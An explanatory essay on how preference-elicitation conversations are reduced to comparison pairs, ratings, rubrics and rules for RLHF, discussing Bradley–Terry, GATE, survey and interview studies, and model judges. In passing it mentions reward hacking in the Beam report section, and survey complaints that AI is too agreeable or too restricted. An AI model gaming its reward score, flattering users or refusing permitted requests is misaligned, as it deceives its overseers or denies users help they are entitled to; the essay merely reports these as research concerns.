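# Turning conversations about preferences into comparisons, ratings, rubrics and rules for training AI

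## What does it mean to turn a conversation about preferences into training data?

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In post-training, developers shape how it answers people. Some post-training tasks have a right answer, such as solving an equation or writing a program that passes its tests. For questions without one, such as which of two poems is better or how blunt an editor should be, developers turn to what people prefer. The best-known method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: teach the model to follow instructions, fit a second model to people's judgements of responses, then train the first model to produce responses that the second one scores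 highly.

In conversation, people can attach conditions and reasons to their preferences, stress some over others and admit doubts. An elicitation conversation is a free-form dialogue in which a person or a language model asks questions to find out what someone wants. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) used language models to ask the questions, and reported early evidence that they can sometimes learn a person's preferences more accurately, and with less effort, than older approaches such as having people label examples. But training usually needs something narrower than a dialogue, so turning a conversation into training data means converting it into a choice between two responses, a number, a list of criteria or a written rule.

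### From transcript to trained model

The path from conversation to trained model has four steps: transcript, reduction, reward model and trained model. The transcript is the full text of the elicitation conversation. In the reduction, a person or a model turns the transcript into a narrower form that can be used for training.

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, to reduce the last few turns of a dialogue to structured records of the user's preferences, which help an assistant adapt to that user. The model found 97.5% of the preferences it should have found, but only 37.7% of the records it wrote were correct. The designers chose this balance and filter the records afterwards. The 97.5% figure also covers only preferences that people stated outright, which are the easy ones to find.

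A reward model scores responses, and developers use its scores to train another model. The most common kind, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of the course that goes with his book, is a language model with one small layer added on top. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number.

Then comes the training itself. The model under training writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert gives the quantity to maximise as

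J = E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and responses. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model π has moved from its starting point π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. The conversation appears nowhere in this expression. If the reduction dropped something the person said, the update has no access to it, because the score is all that the update uses. The reward model may fill the gap with a guess based on its other data, and the guess may even be a good one, but it won't be what that person said.

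Most current practice starts from labels rather than conversation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes regularly collecting new human preferences between pairs of responses, along with ratings of attributes such as clarity, tone and focus. The developers use these labels to calibrate a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its judgement of a response, and then train against it. The report says that once this reward model ranked responses accurately and resisted reward hacking (the trained model finding ways to score well without answering well), training steadily improved the model's conversation. The developers measured this with an in-house comparison, so the result isn't independent.

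### The four forms

A comparison pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label marking the one the judge prefers. Lambert's example is a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One response explains that the atmosphere scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other trails off into "it's basically just physics", and the annotator picks the first. Developers fit the reward model to comparison pairs in the third step of the path. Part of their appeal is that, as Lambert argues in *Lecture 8*, people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves.

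A rating is a number given to a single response, say 4 out of 5 for a correct but plain sentence about Paris. Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairs and keeps ratings as extra information about a response. Developers can also turn ratings into pairs by matching a high-rated response with a low-rated one, or use ratings to calibrate a judge, as the Beam developers do.

A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring a response to a particular prompt. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from OpenAI, contains rubrics collected from members of the public. For the question of whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, the criteria include citing evidence from real pilots and not implying that poorer people are lazy. Hitzig and colleagues use their rubrics to measure existing models. When rubrics are used in training, a model judge,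 which is a language model that chooses, rates or checks criteria in place of a person, checks each new response against the rubric during reinforcement learning, and a formula turns its verdicts into a score. The judge and the rubric together replace the separate reward model that would otherwise have to be fitted to comparison pairs first.

A rule, or principle, is a written statement of how a system should behave across many prompts, and a set of rules is a constitution. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models and explained how it uses the document. Claude itself generates training data from the constitution, including conversations where it might be relevant, responses that follow it, and rankings of possible responses. A rule can therefore affect training through the examples and comparisons that a model generates from it. OpenAI has a similar public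 document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models are intended to behave. In August 2025 OpenAI described a first attempt to gather preferences from the public, translate them into behavioural guidance and propose changes to the Spec.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To fit a reward model to comparison pairs, developers need a formula that connects scores with choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p, and takes the probability that a judge picks A over B to be A's share of the total, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). A neural network naturally puts out numbers of any size, negative ones included, so the modern version writes each strength as e^r. The formula then becomes

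P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made come out as probable. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people choose A about 73 times in 100. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31 (with natural logarithms). If the annotator chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and the gradient with respect to the gap is nearly three times as large. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same figures, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores.

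If people actually split 73 to 27 over this pair, a gap of 1 gives the lowest average loss. The gap therefore reflects how reliably people choose A. The formula has no separate term for how much they mind getting B.

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) examines whether a formula suited to ranking players and sports teams is appropriate for reward modelling. The formula works well for a public chatbot leaderboard, where each model is compared many times. The leaderboard cited in the paper has 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, an annotator typically compares each response only once, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response from random comparisons requires at least on the order of N log N. The reward model avoids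 this problem by predicting scores from features of the text, so that a judgement about one response also informs the scores of similar ones. Sun and colleagues prove that this can work, given assumptions about how smoothly the true reward varies.

They also argue that the exact probabilities don't matter, because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, and any transformation of the scores that preserves the order will work. That holds if the developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It seems less safe for the objective J above, which weighs the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Widening the gaps between scores changes that balance even if the order stays the same.

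Giving each response a single score also relies on an older assumption, that one utility function can represent a person's preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that this is possible if the preferences obey certain axioms. One of these is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. If someone instead prefers C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their preferences, since r(A) would have to exceed r(B), r(B) exceed r(C), and r(C) exceed r(A). Lambert argues that RLHF meets essentially none of the axioms. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing and context, and have many dimensions. He still calls Bradley–Terry "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", which seems fair. The formula became established because it worked in early systems, and training a better chatbot doesn't require the axioms to hold exactly.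 They matter more for checking whether the scores still match what a particular person meant.

### Why reduce at all?

Cost is the plainest reason to have a model, rather than people, score responses during training. Training needs a very large number of scores, all for responses the model has just generated. *MatrixReward* (2026), which trains a model against rubrics of three to five criteria per prompt, describes a small run on eight graphics processors. The run used 16 prompts at each of 480 steps, which makes 7,680 rounds of responses, one per prompt. In one of the paper's scoring methods, a judge compares every pair of responses within a round. If each round had eight responses (a number chosen for illustration), the judge would make 28 comparisons per round and 215,040 in all. Lambert puts the cost of a human label at $1 to more than $10, and that of a label from an AI model at under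 one cent. At those prices, human comparisons for this run would cost at least $215,000, while a model judge's would cost less than about $2,150. Training would also have to wait for people at every step.

The argument is strong against asking Ana, or anyone else, to score each response in person, but weaker against giving the judge more text. A developer can include the whole transcript with each request without reducing it first, though this makes every score more expensive.

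Developers also want to combine many people's views, and they can average ratings but not conversations. In the CoVal study, about 1,000 people in 19 countries rated criteria on a scale from −10 to 10, so Hitzig and colleagues could average their views. Written rules can be combined more loosely. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that the crowd shared, then adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and set some aside. Neither procedure is neutral. Lambert cites Arrow's 1950 theorem that no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a collective one while satisfying a few basic conditions of fairness. Hitzig and colleagues concede that the shorter version of their rubrics often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

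Consistency is a third consideration. A person may judge the same response differently on different days, while a fixed scoring function always gives it the same score, which makes training easier. But a fixed function can become outdated. The Beam developers periodically recalibrated their automated judge because its preferences could drift away from people's as the trained model's behaviour shifted.

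The four forms also differ greatly in how easily people can audit them. Hitzig and colleagues present a rubric as something people can "read, audit, and debate". Anthropic says specific rules make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, but warns that they can misfire in situations nobody foresaw. For that reason, its constitution consists mostly of explained values, with firm rules only for some especially high-stakes behaviour. An outside reader can learn much less from a set of comparison pairs, and almost nothing from the numbers inside a reward model. Lambert notes that even when a specification is published, outsiders cannot check the links from it to the data and from the data to the model's behaviour, because companies keep that part of the work closed. Ease of audit is a good reason to use rubrics and rules, but the case for pairs and ratings rests on cost and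 on how easily they can be combined.

### An invented example

Ana is an invented person. She writes essays, some of them arguments and some about her own life, and she wants a language model to comment on her drafts. When it asks what sort of feedback she would like, she answers:

> Be blunt about my arguments. Go gently when the piece is personal, because harshness makes me stop writing. A factual error matters far more than a clumsy sentence. I'm not sure I want sentences rewritten.

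Her request for gentleness has a condition, that the piece is personal, and a reason, that harshness makes her stop writing. Her remark about errors shows the strength of her preference, meaning how much more she cares about one thing than another, though "far more" is not a number. Her last sentence expresses doubt about whether she wants her sentences rewritten, which is different from not caring either way. Some personal essays also contain arguments, and she has not said whether the model should be blunt about those.

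## What do people say when they are asked in conversation what they want?

Most real answers are less tidy than Ana's. People questioned by a chatbot volunteered conditions, reasons and hedges, even when the question called for a single word. In one set of sessions, the chatbot asked when it would be ethical to steal a loaf of bread. One person probably wouldn't object to taking it from a large corporation to feed their family, but thought that stealing to get back at the corporation "would be a problem". Another person, asked a yes-or-no question about which email addresses should count as valid, wanted to allow subdomains and underscores but not plus signs. A third, asked whether they enjoyed articles about science and technology, replied "Sometimes".

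These exchanges come from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, in which Li, Tamkin, Goodman and Andreas introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE). It is still one of the few methods that researchers have tested by comparing what people said with what they later chose.

### Questions written by a language model

GATE combines two older ways of telling a model what someone wants. In the first, the person labels examples, which is easy but only lets them react to the examples they are shown. Some systems choose each new example based on the labels so far. In the second, the person writes a description, which can contain anything but requires them to foresee every awkward case without help. With GATE, a language model reads the exchange so far and writes the next question, and the person can answer at any length.

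Li and colleagues express the aim as a quantity to minimise, averaged over people:

E[α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))]

Here s is what the person provides, in this case the transcript, and C(s) is the effort it takes them. The person's own judgements are f, the judgements a model predicts from s are f̂(s), and A is the distance between the two. The weights α and β set the relative importance of effort and accuracy. The researchers gave everyone five minutes and compared how well a model could then predict each person's judgements, rather than optimising this expression directly.

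The study tested three kinds of question. In the first, the model invented an example for the person to judge, such as an article on yoga and mental health. These examples can present cases the person might never have thought of. In the second, the model asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person enjoys reading about health and wellness. These questions can be more abstract than examples and are still easy to answer. In the third, the model asked an open-ended question, such as which hobbies the person enjoys and why. These can bring out the broadest information, though some are too broad to answer comfortably.

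The sessions were more limited than ordinary conversations. In early trials the researchers let people talk freely with the model, but it repeated itself, became incoherent or drifted off task in response to the latest remark. They therefore restricted each session to one kind of question and told participants not to ask questions of their own, because the model could not answer them. Participants could add conditions to their answers but could not get a question clarified.

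The model was an old version of GPT-4, from June 2023, and its trouble with free conversation probably reflects the model more than the method. The researchers found a different weakness when they tried Mixtral, one of the best open models in early 2024. One person mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction. More than ten turns later Mixtral was still asking about it, and the person asked to talk about running instead. Mixtral then asked whether they had read about running as a way to build resilience, "either in a post-apocalyptic scenario or in real-world emergency preparedness". Training data made from that transcript would be mostly about one interest, with very little on the rest of the person's reading.

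### How well do the answers predict later choices?

The study had 388 participants, who each took part in one session. Li and colleagues assigned 19 to 31 people to each combination of method and subject. The subjects were which online articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal bread, and which strings of text look like email addresses. For email addresses, the researchers wanted people's intuitions rather than the official rules.

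After the five minutes, each person judged 16 articles, 28 bread scenarios or 54 email addresses that had played no part in the elicitation. These held-out judgements served as the test. GPT-4 then used the person's transcript to estimate the probability that they would say yes to each case.

The score, p(correct), is the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose. If the model put the chance of a yes at 0.8, p(correct) is 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues preferred this to counting right answers because, in pilot runs, a model that had to give a definite answer instead of a probability sometimes predicted the same answer for every case.

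They also wanted to reward speed. They plotted the gain in p(correct) after each minute, compared with a model that knew nothing about the person, and took the area under the curve. Suppose two methods both end 0.10 above the starting point. One climbs steadily to that level in the first minute and stays there, and the other climbs steadily for all five. The areas are 0.45 and 0.25, so the faster method scores much better although both finish level. (The numbers are invented.)

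The main alternative was a written prompt: people spent up to five minutes describing their preferences in a paragraph, and GPT-4 made its predictions from that. For articles, further groups labelled real news stories. On the area measure, open-ended questions significantly outperformed every alternative method for articles and emails. For the bread scenarios they only matched the written prompts, and no version of GATE was significantly better. The researchers attributed the lack of significance to the number of people they could afford to recruit. With about 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of modest size, so the result for these moral questions is inconclusive.

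GATE's advantage also depends on the measure. It was still generally ahead on p(correct) at the end of the five minutes, but the differences were often not significant, so part of its advantage was reaching that level sooner. When the researchers reran the predictions with GPT-4o, a later model, open-ended questions kept their significant lead for articles but did less well for emails, so the result for articles looks more solid.

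In the email sessions, one participant in the written-prompt group said that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted "user@domain.edu" during the test. The participant seems to have made a rule out of the addresses that came to mind. A developer who copied that sentence into a written rule would have recorded the person's words accurately but got their preference wrong. For emails, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with written prompts than with no information, although Li and colleagues say this may be noise.

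Prompt writers also overestimated how much they had covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, those writing about articles rated their coverage 5.3 on average before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterward. For the bread scenarios, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. While describing what they want, people can't easily tell which cases they have forgotten.

Sometimes the reader of the transcript may be mistaken instead. When the chatbot asked whether an address should contain at least one full stop after the @ sign, one person said no, but later accepted "user@domain.edu", which contains one. The two answers are compatible, since a person can think a full stop unnecessary without wanting to forbid it. But GPT-4o had predicted that the person would reject the address, and the researchers describe the earlier answer as noise. The older GPT-4 correctly predicted that the person would accept it.

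Li and colleagues had language models stand in for participants by playing invented people with assigned interests or moral outlooks. The results tracked those from real people for articles and emails but not for the moral questions.

### What 1,500 people wrote when a survey asked them

GATE measures whether an answer predicts a choice, but it covered narrow topics and all its participants lived in the United States. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines the broader question of what people want from AI systems in general. It analyses 1,500 answers from PRISM, a dataset that pairs a survey with people's conversations with language models. The respondents were English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, with little coverage of the Global South.

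The survey asked people to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave and to describe, in two to five sentences, the traits it should have. Their written answers averaged 40 words, and nobody asked them follow-up questions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the answers as "top of mind" preferences. Someone who didn't mention politeness may have taken it for granted.

One researcher read every answer and coded it against a list of about 50 values, marking each value as wanted, rejected or mixed. Respondents asked for truthfulness most often (49%), and no other value reached 25%. Most of them just used words such as "factual" or "accurate", but those who elaborated meant different things. Some wanted the system to present all sides and let them decide. Some wanted claims with reliable sources, preferably ones that experts agree on, and a smaller group referred to science or peer review. Others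 wanted truths that are unpopular or that "political correctness" would suppress. Many also wanted the system to admit when it doesn't know.

These wishes can conflict, even when two people both ask for truth. On a disputed medical question, one might prefer a response that gives the expert consensus with references, while the other might prefer one that presents the dissenters on equal terms. A tally that records both people as wanting truthfulness omits this disagreement, which would reappear when they had to choose between the two responses.

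People disagreed on other matters. About 15% of respondents mentioned whether a system should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% did not, and 10% had mixed feelings. One person wanted to feel as though they were talking to a real person, while another found the idea "very creepy". Some people who wanted warmth knew it would be an act, including one who asked the system to "create the illusion that it can empathize". About 11% mentioned guardrails, the limits on what a system will discuss or produce. Of these, 65% were in favour, 23% were against, and the rest had mixed views.

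Many answers included exceptions. One person wrote that a system "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", and another ruled out abusive language "unless expressly requested". Several people wanted guardrails that a user could override after a warning. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't count these conditional wishes, saying in one place that people expressed them "often" and in another "sometimes". The closest figure is the 12% who asked for customisation, but that category combines people who wanted behaviour to vary with the situation and people who wanted a system fitted to them personally. The survey asked people to specify how the system should adapt to different contexts, so the answers show that people readily state conditions when asked, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

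The coding itself was uncertain. A second researcher independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two people's agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.49. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree and p_e is the share on which chance alone would make them agree. Two coders who agree on 90% of answers when chance would produce 80% have a kappa of 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.49 is moderate. A language model and a human coder reached 0.55 on the same sample, although the model assigned values more freely.

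That figure is low for an apparently simple step. Two people read the same 40 words and often could not agree which values the writer had asked for. Some of the disagreement arose because the coders held different but consistent views of what "helpful" or "customisation" covered. More discussion between them would probably have helped, but only the writers knew what they had meant, and nobody could go back and ask them. The broad pattern seems reliable, since nine of the ten most common values were the same in the human coding and the language model's, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

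Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also examined 50 of the conversations that PRISM participants had with language models. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases the person chose the response with the most mistakes. Two cases are weak evidence, but they show how someone who sincerely asks for truth can still choose an inaccurate response, because they may lack the knowledge or time to check its claims. For accuracy, what people say they want can therefore be a better guide than what they choose.

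### Interviews with 80,508 people

Interviewers can ask what someone means by "truthful", which isn't possible with a survey form, but interviews used to be too expensive to run in large numbers. Anthropic (2025) introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude with instructions for conducting research interviews. Researchers set the goals and Claude drafts questions, which the researchers revise. Claude then interviews each person, adapting its follow-up questions to the answers, and helps researchers analyse the transcripts. In the first test, it interviewed 1,250 professionals about AI in their work, for about 10 to 15 minutes each.

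The full-scale version followed within weeks. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages, conducted during one week in December 2025. Everyone answered a fixed set of questions, including what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, and Claude asked follow-ups.

Follow-up questions changed what people appeared to want. Many began by talking about productivity, but when Claude asked what they hoped it would make possible, some turned out to want time with their families. A person in Colombia said that AI had made them more efficient at work, and that the previous Tuesday this had let them cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. If the survey had stopped after one answer, this person's response would probably have been categorized as a wish for efficiency.

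Anthropic used classifiers built on Claude to sort the 80,508 transcripts, which were too many for a team to read closely. One classifier assigned each person a single main wish from a list of nine. The largest category, at 18.8%, was professional excellence, which covers handing routine work to AI to concentrate on harder problems. Personal transformation followed at 13.7% and life management at 13.5%. About 1% of people expressed no wish that fit the list. A separate classifier recorded concerns and could assign several to the same person. Respondents raised 2.3 distinct concerns on average, most often that AI is unreliable.

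Because wishes are treated differently from worries, a person who wanted both to run a business and to see more of their children counts only once, under whichever wish Claude judged to be the main one. The category does not record how the two wishes are connected, even if the interview does. Anthropic partly makes up for this with a further analysis of benefits and harms that occur together. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear depending on it. An Israeli lawyer who used AI to review contracts also worried about losing the ability to read them unaided, which the category for the lawyer's wishes would not reveal.

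Anthropic acknowledges that the sample was skewed, because it consisted of active users who already found Claude worth using. Interviewees were also asked about their hopes before their fears, which may have encouraged them to describe their fears as the reverse of their hopes. Because the questions were about the place of AI in people's lives, the answers give a developer little help in deciding which of two replies to a particular request is better. Some complaints are more helpful, such as the worries that AI is too restricted (nearly 12% of people) or that it is too agreeable and fails to push back (nearly 11%). Ana's request for bluntness about her arguments fits the second complaint.

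Among the professionals Anthropic interviewed in the earlier test, 65% described AI's main role in their work as helping them with tasks and 35% as doing tasks for them. In a separate analysis of real conversations with Claude, the shares were 47% and 49%. The gap is large enough that a developer shouldn't treat an interview as a record of behaviour, though it doesn't prove that people misdescribed themselves. The two groups were different, and some people may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, which wouldn't appear in the conversation.

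Anthropic is fairly general about how it uses the results. It writes that the interviews give a sense of what people want from AI, "which informs how we build Claude", and that they pointed to new research questions, including whether Claude improves people's wellbeing over time. Its notice to people who took part in December 2025 says it will use their responses for research, for publication and to "improve our models and services". For sessions after 23 March 2026, it refers participants to a supplementary policy that allows it to use interview data for purposes including model training. The policy doesn't show whether Anthropic has trained on the data, and Anthropic doesn't describe a method for turning these interviews into comparison pairs, ratings, rubrics or rules. It has published a social study that has some influence on Claude, but outsiders can't trace that influence.

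### Do people have these preferences before anyone asks?

All this work assumes that people already have preferences and that a good question brings them out, but many psychologists doubt that this is generally true. In a 1991 paper subtitled "Is There Anything in There?", the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff contrasted two views. In the first, people have settled values on almost any question, and the asker must avoid distorting them. In the second, people have settled values on only a few basic or familiar matters and work out the rest when asked. If the second view is right, the wording and order of the questions help to produce the answer.

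Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic collected much of the evidence for the second view in their 2006 book *The Construction of Preference*. The best-known finding, which they first published in 1971, involves pairs of bets with similar average winnings, one offering a high chance of a small prize and the other a low chance of a large one. Many people choose the safer bet but name a higher price for the riskier one. Someone with a fixed internal ranking should favour the same bet both times. A likely explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. The same thing could happen with training data. A person might choose response A over response B in a comparison, then rate B higher, without making a mistake in either task.

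The argument that people construct their preferences when asked is weakest for things they know well. Someone who has read a newspaper for years probably knows whether they like its sports pages. Few people have an equally settled view on how much an AI system should rewrite their sentences. The participant who insisted on .com or .co.uk also seems to have composed an answer on the spot.

Li and colleagues tested whether their method, GATE, had changed people's minds. For each test question, they compared the share of people who answered yes after a GATE session with the share who answered yes after writing a prompt. The shares were close, so the researchers concluded that the language model's questions had not shifted people's preferences.

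The finding is evidence against the worry that the chatbot's questions pushed people in a common direction. It doesn't show whether being asked at all forms preferences. The prompt writers had also just spent up to five minutes working out what they thought, so the study compared two ways of asking, and any effect of being asked at all would have been the same in both groups. The test also would not detect changes that cancel out, with some people moving towards yes and others towards no. With about 30 prompt writers per subject, chance alone typically moves a share near one half by about nine percentage points, so only a fairly large shift would stand out on a single question. Participants did report that GATE's questions raised points they had not considered, especially about stealing bread and about emails, and some of those points probably affected some people's judgements.

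Anthropic's follow-up questions raise the same problem. When a person starts by talking about email and ends by talking about their family, Claude may have uncovered a deeper wish, or the question about underlying hopes may have prompted a more admirable answer than the person would otherwise have given. The transcript looks the same either way, so telling the two apart would require a comparison group of people who had not been interviewed, and a second round of questions some weeks later to see which answers had lasted.

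The two views also imply different ways of interviewing. If people already have preferences, the best interviewer is neutral and says little. If people form preferences as they answer, the interviewer also has to explain the consequences, because people who don't know them may form a preference they would soon abandon. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale lean towards this second approach. They cite evidence that making a model warmer makes it less accurate, and suggest that future studies tell people about such trade-offs when asking what they want. That would probably produce better-considered answers, though whoever describes the trade-off would then influence those answers.

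## How does a conversation become comparison pairs?

A transcript can include many preferences without containing a comparison pair. To create one, a developer can choose two responses based on the conversation and ask the person which they prefer, or have a model judge read the transcript and choose for them. A model can also write one response given the stated preference and another without it, and the developer labels the first as preferred before anyone compares the two.

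### Asking the person to choose

On Chatbot Arena, a public website for testing models, people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and rank them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studies conversations collected there. The user's question is the prompt, but the site doesn't use a description of the user's tastes to choose the two answers. After an elicitation conversation, a developer can choose pairs based on what the person said, much as GATE's language model tailored its examples to a person's earlier answers.

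Here are two pairs that a developer might show Ana.

| Ana's draft | Response she would probably prefer | Other response |
|---|---|---|
| A personal essay about her grandmother's last summer | "The scene in the kitchen is the heart of this piece, and I wanted more of it. You might end there, since the last paragraph explains what readers already feel." | "The last paragraph explains what readers already feel. Cut it." |
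| An argument that dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1991 | "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989, not 1991, so your timeline is wrong." | "Your second sentence is clumsy. Split it after the first clause." |

The first label records only that Ana prefers the gentler comment on this essay. It doesn't show that her choice depended on the essay being personal, or that harshness makes her stop writing. The second label shows that errors matter more to her than clumsy sentences, but not that they matter far more, because she would make the same choice if the difference were slight. Neither pair is about rewriting sentences, because Ana hasn't decided about that and a comparison would make her pick anyway.

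### One inequality per label

It's possible to work out how little a label contributes if the reward is a weighted sum of features:

r(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + … + w_d f_d(x, y)

Each f is a property of the response, such as the number of factual errors it catches, and each w is how much the person cares about that property. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, write the requirement behind each label as r(chosen) > r(rejected). Putting the sum into that requirement gives

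w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w_dΔ_d > 0

where Δᵢ is the chosen response's value for feature i minus the rejected response's value. That is one inequality on d unknown weights.

In Ana's second pair, one response catches an error and the other flags a clumsy sentence. If they are alike in everything else, her choice of the first means that w_error > w_clumsy, but w_error / w_clumsy could be any number above 1.

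To find the ratio, the developer has to vary the numbers. Suppose it lies between 1 and 16. Ana prefers a response that catches one error to a response that flags four clumsy sentences, so the ratio is above 4. She then prefers eight flagged sentences to one caught error, so it is below 8. If she next prefers one caught error to six flagged sentences, it lies between 6 and 8. The developer has now used three further labels to recover roughly what she meant by "far more". The order of the questions matters because, once the developer knows the ratio is above 4, comparing one caught error with two flagged sentences adds nothing. Since Ana said "far more" in the conversation, the developer has a good reason to start well above 1.

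The number of labels needed grows with the number of features. A set of n two-way labels can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. Ten features have nine independent weight ratios, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every inequality unchanged. If each ratio could take any of 16 values, there would be 16⁹ = 2³⁶ combinations, and the developer would need at least 36 labels. That minimum assumes perfectly chosen pairs and a person who always answers consistently. If she picked the better response 73% of the time, as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, the majority of nine independent choices would identify it about 93% of the time. Ana's first two sentences also increase the number of labels needed, because bluntness about arguments and bluntness about personal pieces need separate weights with opposite signs.

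A real reward model learns its own features from text instead of adding up ten named ones, and it usually starts with labels from many other people. A few of Ana's labels may be enough where her preferences are typical. The argument is strongest where her preferences are unusual, because the other people's labels then train the model toward answers she likes less.

Oprea and Bâra offer a little evidence that models learn even simple features inefficiently from labels. They trained models on a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, some on the text alone and some with explicit terms for length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the text-only models stayed below 0.74, and the best model with the extra terms reached 0.84. In principle, the text-only models could already get all four properties from the text.

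### Letting a model judge choose

A model judge can label thousands of pairs from one transcript, but it can't add information about Ana that the transcript lacks. When it compares one caught error with six flagged sentences, its label depends on its own estimate of how much "far more" means.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) labelled pairs this way in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, using WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their logs. They wanted help with tasks and nobody was interviewing them, so their preferences appear mostly in requests and complaints.

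The researchers, most of them at Meta, first had a language model summarise each user's past conversations as a "persona", which might note that the user likes statistics and concrete evidence. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then wrote 64 responses to a request, and an existing reward model scored them using the persona. The highest-scoring response was paired with the lowest-scoring one, with the highest marked as preferred and the lowest as rejected. Because the persona is a summary, some detail from the conversations was lost before scoring.

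The personas helped. When OpenAI's o3 model judged which response suited the user better, it chose the trained model's over ChatGPT's original 61.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for a model trained with the same reward model but no personas. Ten recruited participants also compared 50 pairs each and preferred the trained model to the original Llama in 74.0% of cases, but they were judging on behalf of the WildChat users, none of whom took part.

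Agreement between model judges and people varies widely. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science graduate students read a user's profile and made 419 choices between two responses. The model judge matched their majority in 90% of cases, with a kappa of 0.80. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked 288 online participants about the quality of arguments, without giving them any stated preferences. The judge matched the majority 72% of the time, while two participants matched each other only 56% of the time. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave annotators and GPT-4 a checklist of a user's preferences. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators in 57% of cases, and the annotators agreed with one another in 63%.

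The 57% agreement in *WildFeedback* is less bad than it looks beside the 90%. Its kappa of 0.37 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about a third of cases, compared with half for a plain choice between two. The judge also agreed with people nearly as much as they agreed with each other. But all three studies measure agreement with people who weren't in the conversation. If Ana's transcript left something out, the judge and every annotator could make the same wrong guess about it. Detecting that error would require comparing the judge's answers with Ana's own held-out judgements.

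### Building pairs from complaints

Shi and colleagues mainly wanted to build comparison pairs from users' own reactions. They began with 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations and had GPT-4 check each user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision, pointing out a factual error or wanting a different style. About 12.8% of the conversations contained at least one of these signs.

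The researchers tested this step on 50 conversations that people had labelled. GPT-4 was right about 83.3% of the messages it flagged as expressing dissatisfaction, but it found only 48.4% of the messages that did. About half the complaints therefore never reached the dataset, and they were probably the less obvious ones.

Suppose a user asks for an explanation, gets four paragraphs and replies that they wanted something short. GPT-4 summarises the complaint as a preference for concise answers. The conversation up to the long reply becomes the prompt, and the long reply becomes the rejected response. GPT-4 then writes the preferred response by answering the same prompt with the preference in its instructions. Because some users wanted harmful material, the researchers also instructed GPT-4 to keep the response safe. The procedure produced 20,281 pairs. In a second version, the model to be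 trained wrote both responses, with the preference in its instructions only for the preferred one.

The team then asked GPT-4 to judge 500 of the pairs. When GPT-4 wasn't shown the user's preference, it often favoured the response written without that preference. When given the preference as a checklist, it chose the intended response in over 70% of the pairs it had written itself, but in only about half of those from smaller models. Shi and colleagues discarded the smaller models' pairs that failed this check and kept all of GPT-4's. A sizeable minority of the labels they kept may therefore fail the same check.

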